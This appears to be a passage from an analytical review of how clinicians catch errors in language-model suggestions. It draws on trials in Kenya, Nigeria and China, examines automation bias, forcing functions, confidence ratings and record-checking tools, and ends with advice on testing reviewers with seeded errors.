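A reviewer who has found no errors in the last few hundred drafts has some reason to start skimming. AHRQ's term for the loss of attention that follows is "vigilance decrement". *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that people are least likely to catch a decision support system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking, and at the end of a shift.

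This explanation comes from research on older automation. None of the language-model experiments described so far varied the model's error rate while holding everything else constant. In most of them the model was wrong at least one time in eight, which is probably far more often than a hospital would tolerate in a tool it used every day. If rare errors are harder to catch, these experiments overstate how well reviewers would catch errors in practice.

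If a share *e* of suggestions is wrong and reviewers miss a share *m* of those errors, then *e* × *m* of all suggestions are missed errors and *e* × (1 − *m*) are caught errors. Suppose one model is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers miss two-thirds of its errors, as the physicians did in the message simulation. Suppose a better model is wrong 1% of the time, but its reviewers have grown complacent and miss 90% of its errors.

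| Per 1,000 suggestions | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 50 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 33 | 9 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 17 | 1 |
| Checks for each error caught | 60 | 1,000 |

With the better model, the errors that get past review fall from about 3.3 to 0.9 per 100 suggestions, so patients are better off even though reviewers have become much worse at catching errors. Even without review, any model that is wrong less than 3.3% of the time would let fewer errors through than the weaker model does with review.

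If each check takes half a minute, reviewers need half an hour to catch one error from the weaker model and more than eight hours to catch one from the better model. Eight hours would be little time to spend catching a missed blood clot, but far too much for a misspelled drug name that the pharmacist would query anyway.

The arithmetic assumes that all errors are equally harmful, but the better model's remaining errors might be more dangerous. The 90% is also a guess. Still, the example shows that the number of errors caught is a bad way to judge a review process. That number falls from 17 to 1, while the number of errors reaching patients drops by almost three-quarters. A manager who saw only the number caught could conclude that the model was now nearly perfect or that the reviewers had stopped working, and either conclusion would be partly wrong.

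### Answering before looking

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who reads the model's diagnosis first may look for findings that fit it instead of working out her own. One remedy is to make her commit to a diagnosis before she sees the model's. This is a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are older examples.

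Before chatbots were in common use, Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but picked the wrong ingredient in three of every twelve scored questions. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

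The figures below are for finding the right ingredient to remove. The paper gives the first two rows, and the third follows roughly from them.

| Right answers | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to slow down more than tripled their accuracy, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have used the AI slightly less when it was right. Making people more sceptical usually has this drawback. The trade-off may be worthwhile in medicine, where accepting a bad suggestion can do more damage than ignoring a good one, but that depends on the task.

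The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than the others. The participants were also members of the public judging photographs of food, so the results may not all apply to hospitals. People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and this finding probably does carry over. A hospital that lets its clinicians choose the interface they like best may end up with the one that reduces over-reliance least.

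In a more recent trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians work through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's opinion before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted their answers into the model and could revise them. The model was also supposed to produce a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

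Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's opinion before answering and 82% when they saw it after giving a first answer. The difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about ten points. The physicians who answered first had scored 75% before seeing the model's opinion, but some of their improvement may have come from thinking about the case twice.

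On the decisions that matter most for the patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, physicians scored 8.9% higher (1.1% to 16%) when they saw the model's opinion before answering rather than after. Anchoring would be expected to lower scores if the model's opinion were poor, but the model alone averaged 87%, so a physician who stuck closely to its opinion would usually have gained. Answering first ought to help when the model is wrong, but Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the trial or report those cases separately. They report that, among physicians who answered first, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's opinion and fell in 12 (8% of the total).

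The order also affected the model. When it received the physician's answers along with the case, its list of possible diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. The answers evidently influenced the model despite an instruction in the prompt to disregard them. A physician who asks for a second opinion this way may get her own opinion back and feel reassured by it.

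This makes the comparison hard to interpret, since the group that answered first also got less independent advice. A simple fix is for the software to have the model answer before it receives the physician's view, and to hide that answer until she has committed to her own. Someone should repeat the trial with that change and with some wrong advice.

Everett and colleagues think the design of their tool mattered more than the order. In an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring, ordinary GPT-4 had barely helped physicians. The customised version raised their scores by seven to ten points, though GPT-4 on its own did no better than before. The customised version laid out disagreements for the physician to resolve, which may well explain the improvement. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, so practice could account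 for some of the difference.

Answering first does not reliably protect reviewers from wrong advice. All the dermatology physicians answered before they saw the model's advice, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong. The better argument for answering first may be educational, and it seems worthwhile for that reason even if it catches few errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervision scheme called DEFT-AI, in which trainees must state their own reasoning before they review the AI's, so that they keep practising it.

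Requiring a first answer is less practical for drafts, because a doctor who has already written her own reply has no use for the model's. Before opening the draft, she could instead jot down the one or two points a reply must contain, which would take seconds and might help her notice omissions. Nobody seems to have tested this. There is some reason to think it would also help with notes. AHRQ cites the generation effect, in which people remember information better if they produced it themselves, and warns that clinicians who leave the notes to a scribe may recall less about the patient.

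### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Software might help direct reviewers' attention when they can't examine everything closely. Qazi and colleagues tried this after finding in an earlier trial that a course in AI did not stop physicians from accepting planted errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, they gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations.

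Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical benchmarks, and a coloured rating of each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each stated how confident they were in the recommendation, and the software averaged the three:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy
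- orange if it was above that but less than 100%
- green only if it was 100%

The physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike most remedies in this field, this one improved reasoning scores in a randomised trial with physicians, a current type of model and planted errors. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be anything from trivial to large.

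Qazi and colleagues call the ratings a nudge, meaning a cue that changes behaviour without restricting anyone's choices. A pure nudge would work by getting physicians to pay attention, but a red light also shows that three models together rated the recommendation as doubtful. A physician could do better just by avoiding recommendations marked red, without examining the case more carefully. To separate the two effects, a trial would need a third group that got an equally prominent reminder to check, with no hint about which recommendations were wrong.

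The distinction matters when the ratings are wrong. If physicians are paying more attention, they should still catch some errors that are marked green. If they are following the colours, they will miss those errors, and they will be relying on two automated systems instead of one.

The rating models may also have had an easier task than they would in practice, because the researchers put the errors into the recommendations and the models would probably not have made those mistakes themselves. ChatGPT's own mistakes may be harder for them to catch. GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, was also the adviser, and a model is likely to be confident in an answer it would give again. The other two raters might share some of its mistakes. Repeating the trial with ChatGPT's real errors would show how much this matters.

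The main result also does not show whether physicians made less use of correct advice, because the score combines all six cases. If the nudge made no difference on the three cases with correct recommendations, it raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. If it made physicians reject some good advice, it raised scores on the flawed cases by more than that and lowered them on the others. The second is a real possibility, because a correct recommendation would show orange if even one of the three models had slightly less than full confidence. A hospital thinking of adopting such a system should ask for separate results for the two sets of cases.

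### Checking a draft against the record

The traffic light shows how confident other models are. A checker that compares a draft with the patient's record bases its objections on stronger evidence and can show the reviewer that evidence. Chung and colleagues built such a checker, VeriFact, using an open model (Llama 3.1 70B) that a hospital could run itself.

VeriFact breaks the draft and all the notes in the patient's record into short statements, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease." For each statement in the draft, it searches the record for the most relevant facts and passes them to the language model. The model labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record, and gives a reason.

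One draft stated that a patient with an infected bile duct "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". A tired reviewer would accept this kind of fluent error because the patient did have septic shock and a breathing tube. VeriFact marked the statement as not supported because, according to the nursing notes, staff had intubated the patient for a procedure.

The best version of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of statements in the 2025 preprint and 93.2% in the later journal version, which Fox and colleagues cite. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact probably checks facts better than the average clinician.

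That comparison is unfair to the clinicians. The researchers compared VeriFact with a consensus, where majority voting had removed most individual errors, but compared each clinician with another clinician, who also makes mistakes. If two clinicians are each right 94% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with each other only about 89% of the time. By this rough calculation, VeriFact is about as good as the average clinician, which is still impressive for software that can check a draft without taking up anyone's time.

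A more serious difficulty is that most statements in a draft are true. VeriFact marked 27 of the 30 statements in the example summary as supported. If its labels were right, a checker that approved everything would have scored 90% on that summary while catching none of the unsupported statements. Reviewers need to know how many unsupported statements a checker catches, and overall agreement doesn't measure that.

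Clinicians often disagree about which statements in model-written summaries are unsupported. When at least one of three clinicians had marked a short statement as not supported, average agreement among the three was 34%. If one clinician objects and the other two don't, agreement is 33%, because only one of the three possible pairs matches. So a typical objection probably came from one clinician alone. Some of these clinicians will have been careless, while others will have noticed something their colleagues missed.

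VeriFact also treats the record as true, so if an earlier note contains a mistake, a draft that repeats it will pass. The software can't confirm anything the patient said at the bedside that nobody wrote down, so it needs a transcript of the consultation to check a scribe's note.

Omissions are even harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight ways of asking a model to check notes against transcripts. It used pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and measured how reliably the model scored the flawed note lower, where 0.5 is chance. Reliability was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the question and taking votes among several answers did not solve the problem.

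According to the researchers, an added statement gives the model something to look up, but the question "Is anything missing?" does not. They got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. A single prompt that did this flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. A slower version that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6% and 2.7%.

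If 18% of notes omit something, as the physicians at Davis reported, then in 1,000 notes the single prompt would flag about 66 of the 180 incomplete notes, along with about 51 complete ones. More than half the flags would be right, which gives reviewers a useful list, but about 114 incomplete notes would go unflagged. The thresholds also did not carry over from the test notes to those of commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the checker on its own notes.

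Checkers might be most useful where errors have become rare. The better model in the earlier example made 10 wrong suggestions in 1,000. If a checker flagged 7 of those and 3% of the correct ones, the reviewer would receive 37 flagged suggestions, about one in five of them wrong. With errors that frequent, the reviewer would probably stay alert, and reading 37 suggestions carefully would take far less time than skimming all 1,000.

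Three of the other 963 drafts are wrong, and reviewers may miss them because they take the lack of a flag as a sign that a draft is sound, as the medical students did when their prescribing software failed to raise an alert. Neither VeriFact's evaluation nor the omission study measured how having such a tool affects clinicians' own checking. Until someone measures this, a hospital that uses a checker would be wise to include some unflagged drafts among those sent for close review, without telling reviewers which ones they are.

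## Does care improve when clinicians are free to accept or reject a model's advice?

In most of the experiments described so far, no patient's treatment depended on whether anyone caught an error. In 2025, researchers in Kenya and Nigeria gave language models to health workers seeing real patients and let the workers use or ignore the advice. Reviewers who read the workers' notes saw an improvement in both countries, but it is much less clear that patients got better care.

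### A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine rather than a medical degree. As the officer fills in the record, a tool called AI Consult sends the entries to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. AI Consult then shows green if the model finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one.

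Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how a model's advice can help a clinician who is free to reject it. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. She then saw a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri could do the stethoscope check herself in a minute, so she didn't have to rely on the model being right.

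*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether patients benefit in general. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. Six Kenyan family physicians, also unaware of the groups, then decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

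Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference was not statistically significant. In absolute terms, the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

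The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported a 16% fall in diagnostic errors in the same network. If clinicians' errors cause half of all treatment failures and the tool prevents 16% of those errors, failures would drop by only 8%, from 20 to about 18.4 per 1,000 patients. This trial would almost certainly have missed that difference. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

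The trial is therefore consistent with a modest benefit or none. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but acknowledge later that the trial was too small to detect rare severe events.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although more patients had failures with the tool than without it. Both can be true because the two groups of officers saw different mixes of patients.

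In an invented example with two clinics, one has sicker patients, and most of its officers happen to have the tool.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

Patients do better with the tool in each clinic, but the failure rate across all clinics is higher with it because most patients treated with it come from the clinic where failures are common with or without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

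The Kenyan groups were also unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted analysis allowed for different failure rates at different clinics, and its estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, though each clinic's estimate was very uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the uneven spread is the most likely reason.

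The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, so the raw percentages don't show that the tool did harm. But there were only 196 failures among 103 officers, about two each, so a few officers with unusual results could have shifted either figure.

### How officers responded to red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that had triggered red alerts. They rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral, and 4.2% (42 outputs) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The physicians considered 28.4% of these decisions justified.

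The paper's flow chart shows how officers treated safe and unsafe advice:

| Physicians' rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers followed at least part of the advice in 25 of the 42 unsafe cases. They rejected 40% of the unsafe outputs and 22% of the safe ones, but they were just as likely to follow unsafe advice in full as safe advice. These percentages are rough because there were only 42 unsafe outputs.

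Because most of the advice was safe, under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance. Officers rejected safe advice outright 206 times and followed unsafe advice in full nine times. Korom and colleagues describe a case from the earlier study that shows how serious under-reliance can be. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and a recheck of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the officer saw the alerts, because red alerts did not yet display reliably.

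Even so, the 28.4% probably understates the officers' judgement. In 487 of the 716 decisions that the physicians considered unjustified, the officer had followed part of the advice. The physicians approved 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice in full, and the advice was safe in exactly 180 of those 195 cases. They seem to have equated good judgement with doing everything that safe advice recommended. If an officer carried out two recommendations but skipped a third because the patient couldn't afford the test, the physicians might well have considered the decision unjustified.

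Safe advice may also be unnecessary. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they are seldom wrong. The physicians who reviewed Vanderbilt's order sets likewise rated many more suggestions accurate than useful. The trial does not show how many of the rejections were mistakes or provide the figures needed for RAIR and RSR, because its physicians did not report whether each officer's plan was right before the alert.

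*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an earlier study of the tool also led by Agweyu, looked at what officers changed after receiving advice. In 118 encounters (8.0% of the total), their changes fully removed a risk present in their first notes. The paper also warns of "asymmetric adoption of harmful versus beneficial outputs", so a high overall acceptance rate would not by itself show that officers were using the advice well.

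The review of red alerts leaves out problems that the model failed to flag. In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians reading the notes found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was red, and in 20.5% of those where it was green. The colours were informative, but an officer who took green to mean that the diagnosis was right would often have been wrong.

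### Paired care plans in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compares care plans the same health worker wrote for the same patient before and after receiving a model's advice. This avoids the uneven mix of patients that complicated the Kenyan trial.

The study covered 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano between January and May 2025. The 21 health workers were community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma focused on outreach, prevention and basic care. They examined each patient, wrote a plan, sent it to a language model for comments, and then revised it if they wished. In training for the study, they were told that the comments might be flawed and that they should adopt only the advice they agreed with.

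A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later that day or the next, the physician rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered extra laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, and the physicians saw those results only after treating the patient.

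Health workers changed prescriptions in 54% of cases, diagnoses in 41% and tests in 33%. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. They reported a model error in only 0.5% of visits, though reporting one meant extra paperwork. When they left the study, 56% of the workers said the model had made errors.

The physicians saw little difference between the original and revised plans. They found something wrong with the treatment in 64% of the original plans, and the advice reduced this by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Plans with a missing medicine became 2.5 points less common, and plans with missing care instructions 2.2 points less common, but the number of tests the physicians thought unhelpful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. In about half of cases, the physicians considered the two plans equally harmful or harmless, and in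 the rest they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often than the original.

These ratings come from the later part of the study because a software error meant that physicians at first always saw the original plan before the revised one. Physicians were somewhat better than chance at guessing which plan had been revised. They tended to prefer the plan they thought the model had influenced, so hostility to AI doesn't explain the disappointing result.

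The laboratory tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. This table shows how many patients health workers would have tested before and after the advice, excluding patients with missing results. "Without the condition" means that the patient had a negative test or no relevant symptoms.

| Condition | Tests for patients without it, before → after | Tests for patients with it, before → after | Patients with the condition |
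|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 300 → 278 | 13 → 12 | 15 |
| Urinary tract infection | 25 → 38 | 2 → 3 | 15 |
| Anaemia | 37 → 60 | 4 → 5 | 49 |

The advice cut unnecessary malaria testing but led to many more tests for the other two conditions, which found one extra case of each. At about 50 cents a test, the extra testing might still be worth paying for. A health worker can willingly accept good advice and still make a plan worse, which is how the positive malaria test was lost. The model had advised confirming a positive test before giving treatment, but the worker mistakenly deleted the test and left the antimalarial drug in the plan.

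### Could the health workers pick out the good advice?

The model made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort these by whether following each one would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's or move it further away. About 53% would have brought it closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect.

Health workers followed 34% of the recommendations. Dividing the number they followed by the number they received shows how selective they were:

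| Type of recommendation | Followed when it moved the plan towards the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

Overall, the health workers were barely better than chance at picking the helpful recommendations. They showed some judgement about prescriptions and what to tell patients, but almost none about tests. This may be because health workers can recognise an unsuitable drug from experience, while one more cheap test can seem harmless, but Abaluck and colleagues did not investigate this explanation.

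The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard. Of the 49 patients with anaemia, the physicians would have tested only four, the same number as the health workers before they saw the advice. Some recommendations that moved a plan away from the physician's may therefore have been good, and GPT-5 may have mislabelled others.

Poor notes explain some of the bad advice. The researchers replaced the health workers' descriptions of symptoms and examinations with the physicians', then ran the model again. Its test recommendations moved closer to the physicians' decisions, but its prescription recommendations hardly changed. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

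### Judging from the notes and judging from the patient

Three academic physicians at a university and teaching hospital in Kano also reviewed the plans of 59 patients, and two of them read each case. They relied on the written notes and test results and had not met the patients. Like the on-site physicians, they did not know which plan had followed the model's advice.

The share of plans in which the reviewers found an error fell by 15.8 percentage points after the advice. For the same 59 patients, the on-site physicians' figure fell by 3.6 points, which was not significant. The reviewers also clearly preferred the revised plans overall, but the on-site physicians did not.

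The reviewers had the physician's own notes, which would have revealed some of the health worker's omissions. Tidier notes may still have misled them, because someone who only reads the notes usually can't tell that a well-written plan overlooks a symptom the health worker missed, as a physician who has examined the patient can.

A disagreement about blood pressure seems to account for much of the gap. The prompt instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition, but the model often flagged it anyway. For example, it warned that the painkiller proposed for a patient with joint pain could raise their blood pressure, which was already 163/107. The reviewers gave more credit for changes that addressed blood pressure than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers had four more years of training and may have understood the long-term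 risk better. The on-site physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking blood pressure tablets.

The 59 patients were also unusual because the researchers chose cases where the on-site physician considered the original plan very harmful or saw a big difference between the two plans. The difference between falls of 15.8 and 3.6 points is just small enough that it could be due to chance, according to a rough calculation from the published standard errors. The two groups gave similar estimates of the reduction in long-term harm, at 8.4 and 6.5 points. The study is a good reason not to rely on note review alone, but it doesn't prove that note reviewers are wrong whenever they see an improvement.

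### Fewer errors in the notes of 40,000 visits

The most favourable evidence for AI Consult comes from a review of clinicians' notes. Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics between January and April 2025, with 57 clinicians using the tool and 49 without it. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main part of the study, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

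Some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. The tool flags incomplete notes to clinicians, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters with it and 490 without. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only now started recording the answers would appear to make fewer errors, even though the patient's care had not changed.

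Treatment errors fell by about 20% when language models graded the notes, compared with 13% when human reviewers did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had been revising their notes to satisfy one language model and another was then grading them. The same problem may affect human reviewers to a lesser degree. The human reviewers' agreement on what counted as a diagnostic error was also only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.23, where 1 is perfect).

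Paperwork can't easily explain everything, however. Reviewers also found fewer wrong medicines and fewer incorrect main diagnoses, and those are decisions that affect patients.

Self-reported recovery did not clearly differ between the groups. In follow-up calls about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but only 39% of patients answered. Judging care by whether patients seek more treatment could also be misleading, because it could reward bad prescribing. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they had got the drugs they wanted.

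The randomised trial also found better notes but no clear benefit to patients. In 2,000 consultations that the family physicians reviewed, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. These ratings presumably explain the positive title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the model may have written some of the better notes.

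Agweyu and colleagues found no significant improvement in particular decisions, such as antibiotics for fever or treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, though the numbers were small. Average spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost only 4 cents, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### What differed between the studies

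| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues | Abaluck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Clinical officers, coached to act on alerts | Clinical officers, no extra incentives to use the tool | Community health extension workers |
| Tool | Coloured alerts during the visit | Almost the same tool | Written comments on a finished plan |
| Comparison | Officers without the tool | Officers without the tool | Same worker's plan before the advice |
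| Main evidence | Physicians reading notes | Patients' progress over 14 days | Physicians who examined the patients, and laboratory tests |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | No significant difference in treatment failure | Little or no improvement |

The two Kenyan studies probably reached different results mainly because they measured different outcomes. The tool barely changed between them, so it can't explain the difference. A wrong diagnosis on paper often does no harm within two weeks, because many of the infections that bring people to a clinic clear up whatever the treatment. It may still matter later, as untreated high blood pressure does, but neither study followed patients long enough to find out.

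Coaching may also have helped. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians who could see the alerts left red alerts unresolved in almost as many visits as those who could not, about 35% to 40%. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month and 13% lower afterwards.

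A hospital might want to copy this, but a clinician who obeyed every alert would score very well on the measure, even when the advice was unsafe. Pushing for more compliance was reasonable at Penda because its managers had reviewed the alerts and found them generally good. With a worse model, the same campaign could teach clinicians to stop checking the advice. It would be safer to count justified rejections as successes too.

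The timing of the two Kenyan studies may have hidden some of the tool's benefit. The earlier rollout ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began in the same network four days later. During the rollout, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they were learning to avoid common mistakes. Some of those clinicians were probably in the trial's control group. If they kept their better habits, the difference between the two groups would have been smaller.

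Nigeria's health workers had different training from Kenya's clinical officers and were working beyond their usual role. In 77% of visits, they said they would normally have referred the patient to a physician. They may have been less able than the Kenyan officers to judge the advice, though no study has tested this by giving both groups the same advice. They also knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, and they might have considered each recommendation more carefully if they had. Comparing two plans written within minutes of each other also can't detect the gradual learning that the Kenyan clinicians seem to have shown.

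### Did specialists copy a chatbot's report?

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tried to test directly whether doctors adopted a model's output. Their trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Some patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment, and it wrote the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot on their own (3.1 minutes instead of 4.4).

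Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the specialists' notes for patients who used the chatbot from their notes for other patients. It did no better than chance (P = 0.81), which they call compelling evidence that the doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's content.

That conclusion is too strong. Doctors read the report on the patient's phone, a setup the researchers chose specifically to prevent copying, and spent an average of 15 seconds on it. The classifier might also miss cases where a doctor accepted the chatbot's diagnosis but wrote it up in her own words. The researchers compared how many diagnoses, tests and treatments doctors recorded in each group, but not how often those decisions were right. To learn whether doctors were checking the chatbot's work, they would have needed to look at the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

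## How should a hospital test whether its experts catch wrong suggestions?

A practical way for a hospital to test its reviewers is to plant mistakes, called seeded errors, in the model's suggestions, have reviewers check them in a safe setting, and count the errors that remain when they say they have finished. Planting errors is necessary because, in ordinary use, the hospital usually doesn't know which suggestions are wrong. Satisfaction surveys, acceptance rates and edit rates take less effort to examine, but they can't replace this test.

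### Why the easy measures fall short

Satisfaction survey results can be good even when reviewers are missing errors, as they were in the message simulation, because people can't complain about errors they haven't noticed.

Acceptance rates mix up the reviewer's judgement with the quality of the model. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 drafts are wrong. One reviewer rejects exactly those 50, while another sends them all and rejects 50 sound drafts because she dislikes their tone. Both have an acceptance rate of 95%.

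Edit rates have a similar weakness. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often turn a draft's long paragraphs into bullet lists, move surgical history under its own heading and delete boilerplate. A doctor could make all these edits and still leave a wrong dose in the note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a Davis team is examining whether the vendor's editing figures track physicians' own ratings of the drafts. Even if they don't, a sudden change in editing is a useful warning. If editing halves, the model may have improved or the physicians may have stopped reading the drafts, and someone has to check the notes to find out which.

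### Record what reviewers do without the model

To calculate RAIR and RSR, a hospital needs to know what each expert would answer without the suggestion. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people commit to an answer before they see the suggestion.

When the answer is a number, such as a dose or a risk estimate, "right" and "wrong" may be too crude. Campagner et al. (2026) list a measure for such cases:

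|final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, then sees an estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the doctor has moved three-quarters of the way towards the advice.

When the suggestions are drafts, the hospital needs some reviewers to write the same notes or replies from scratch. Otherwise it may blame the drafts for omissions that people also make in their own notes, as Song and colleagues found.

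Asking for a first answer can also make people better at rejecting wrong advice, as in the experiment with photographs of meals. If the hospital's real tool shows its suggestion immediately, a test that requires a first answer may make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are in practice. The hospital can check this by requiring first answers on a random half of the cases and comparing how many errors reviewers miss in each half.

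### Do the model and the clinicians make the same mistakes?

A second check adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that before launching a tool, each hospital measure how much its clinicians' errors overlap with the model's. Evaluators record clinicians' unaided diagnoses and plans, run a fixed version of the model on the same information, and sort the cases by whether the clinician, the model, both or neither was wrong.

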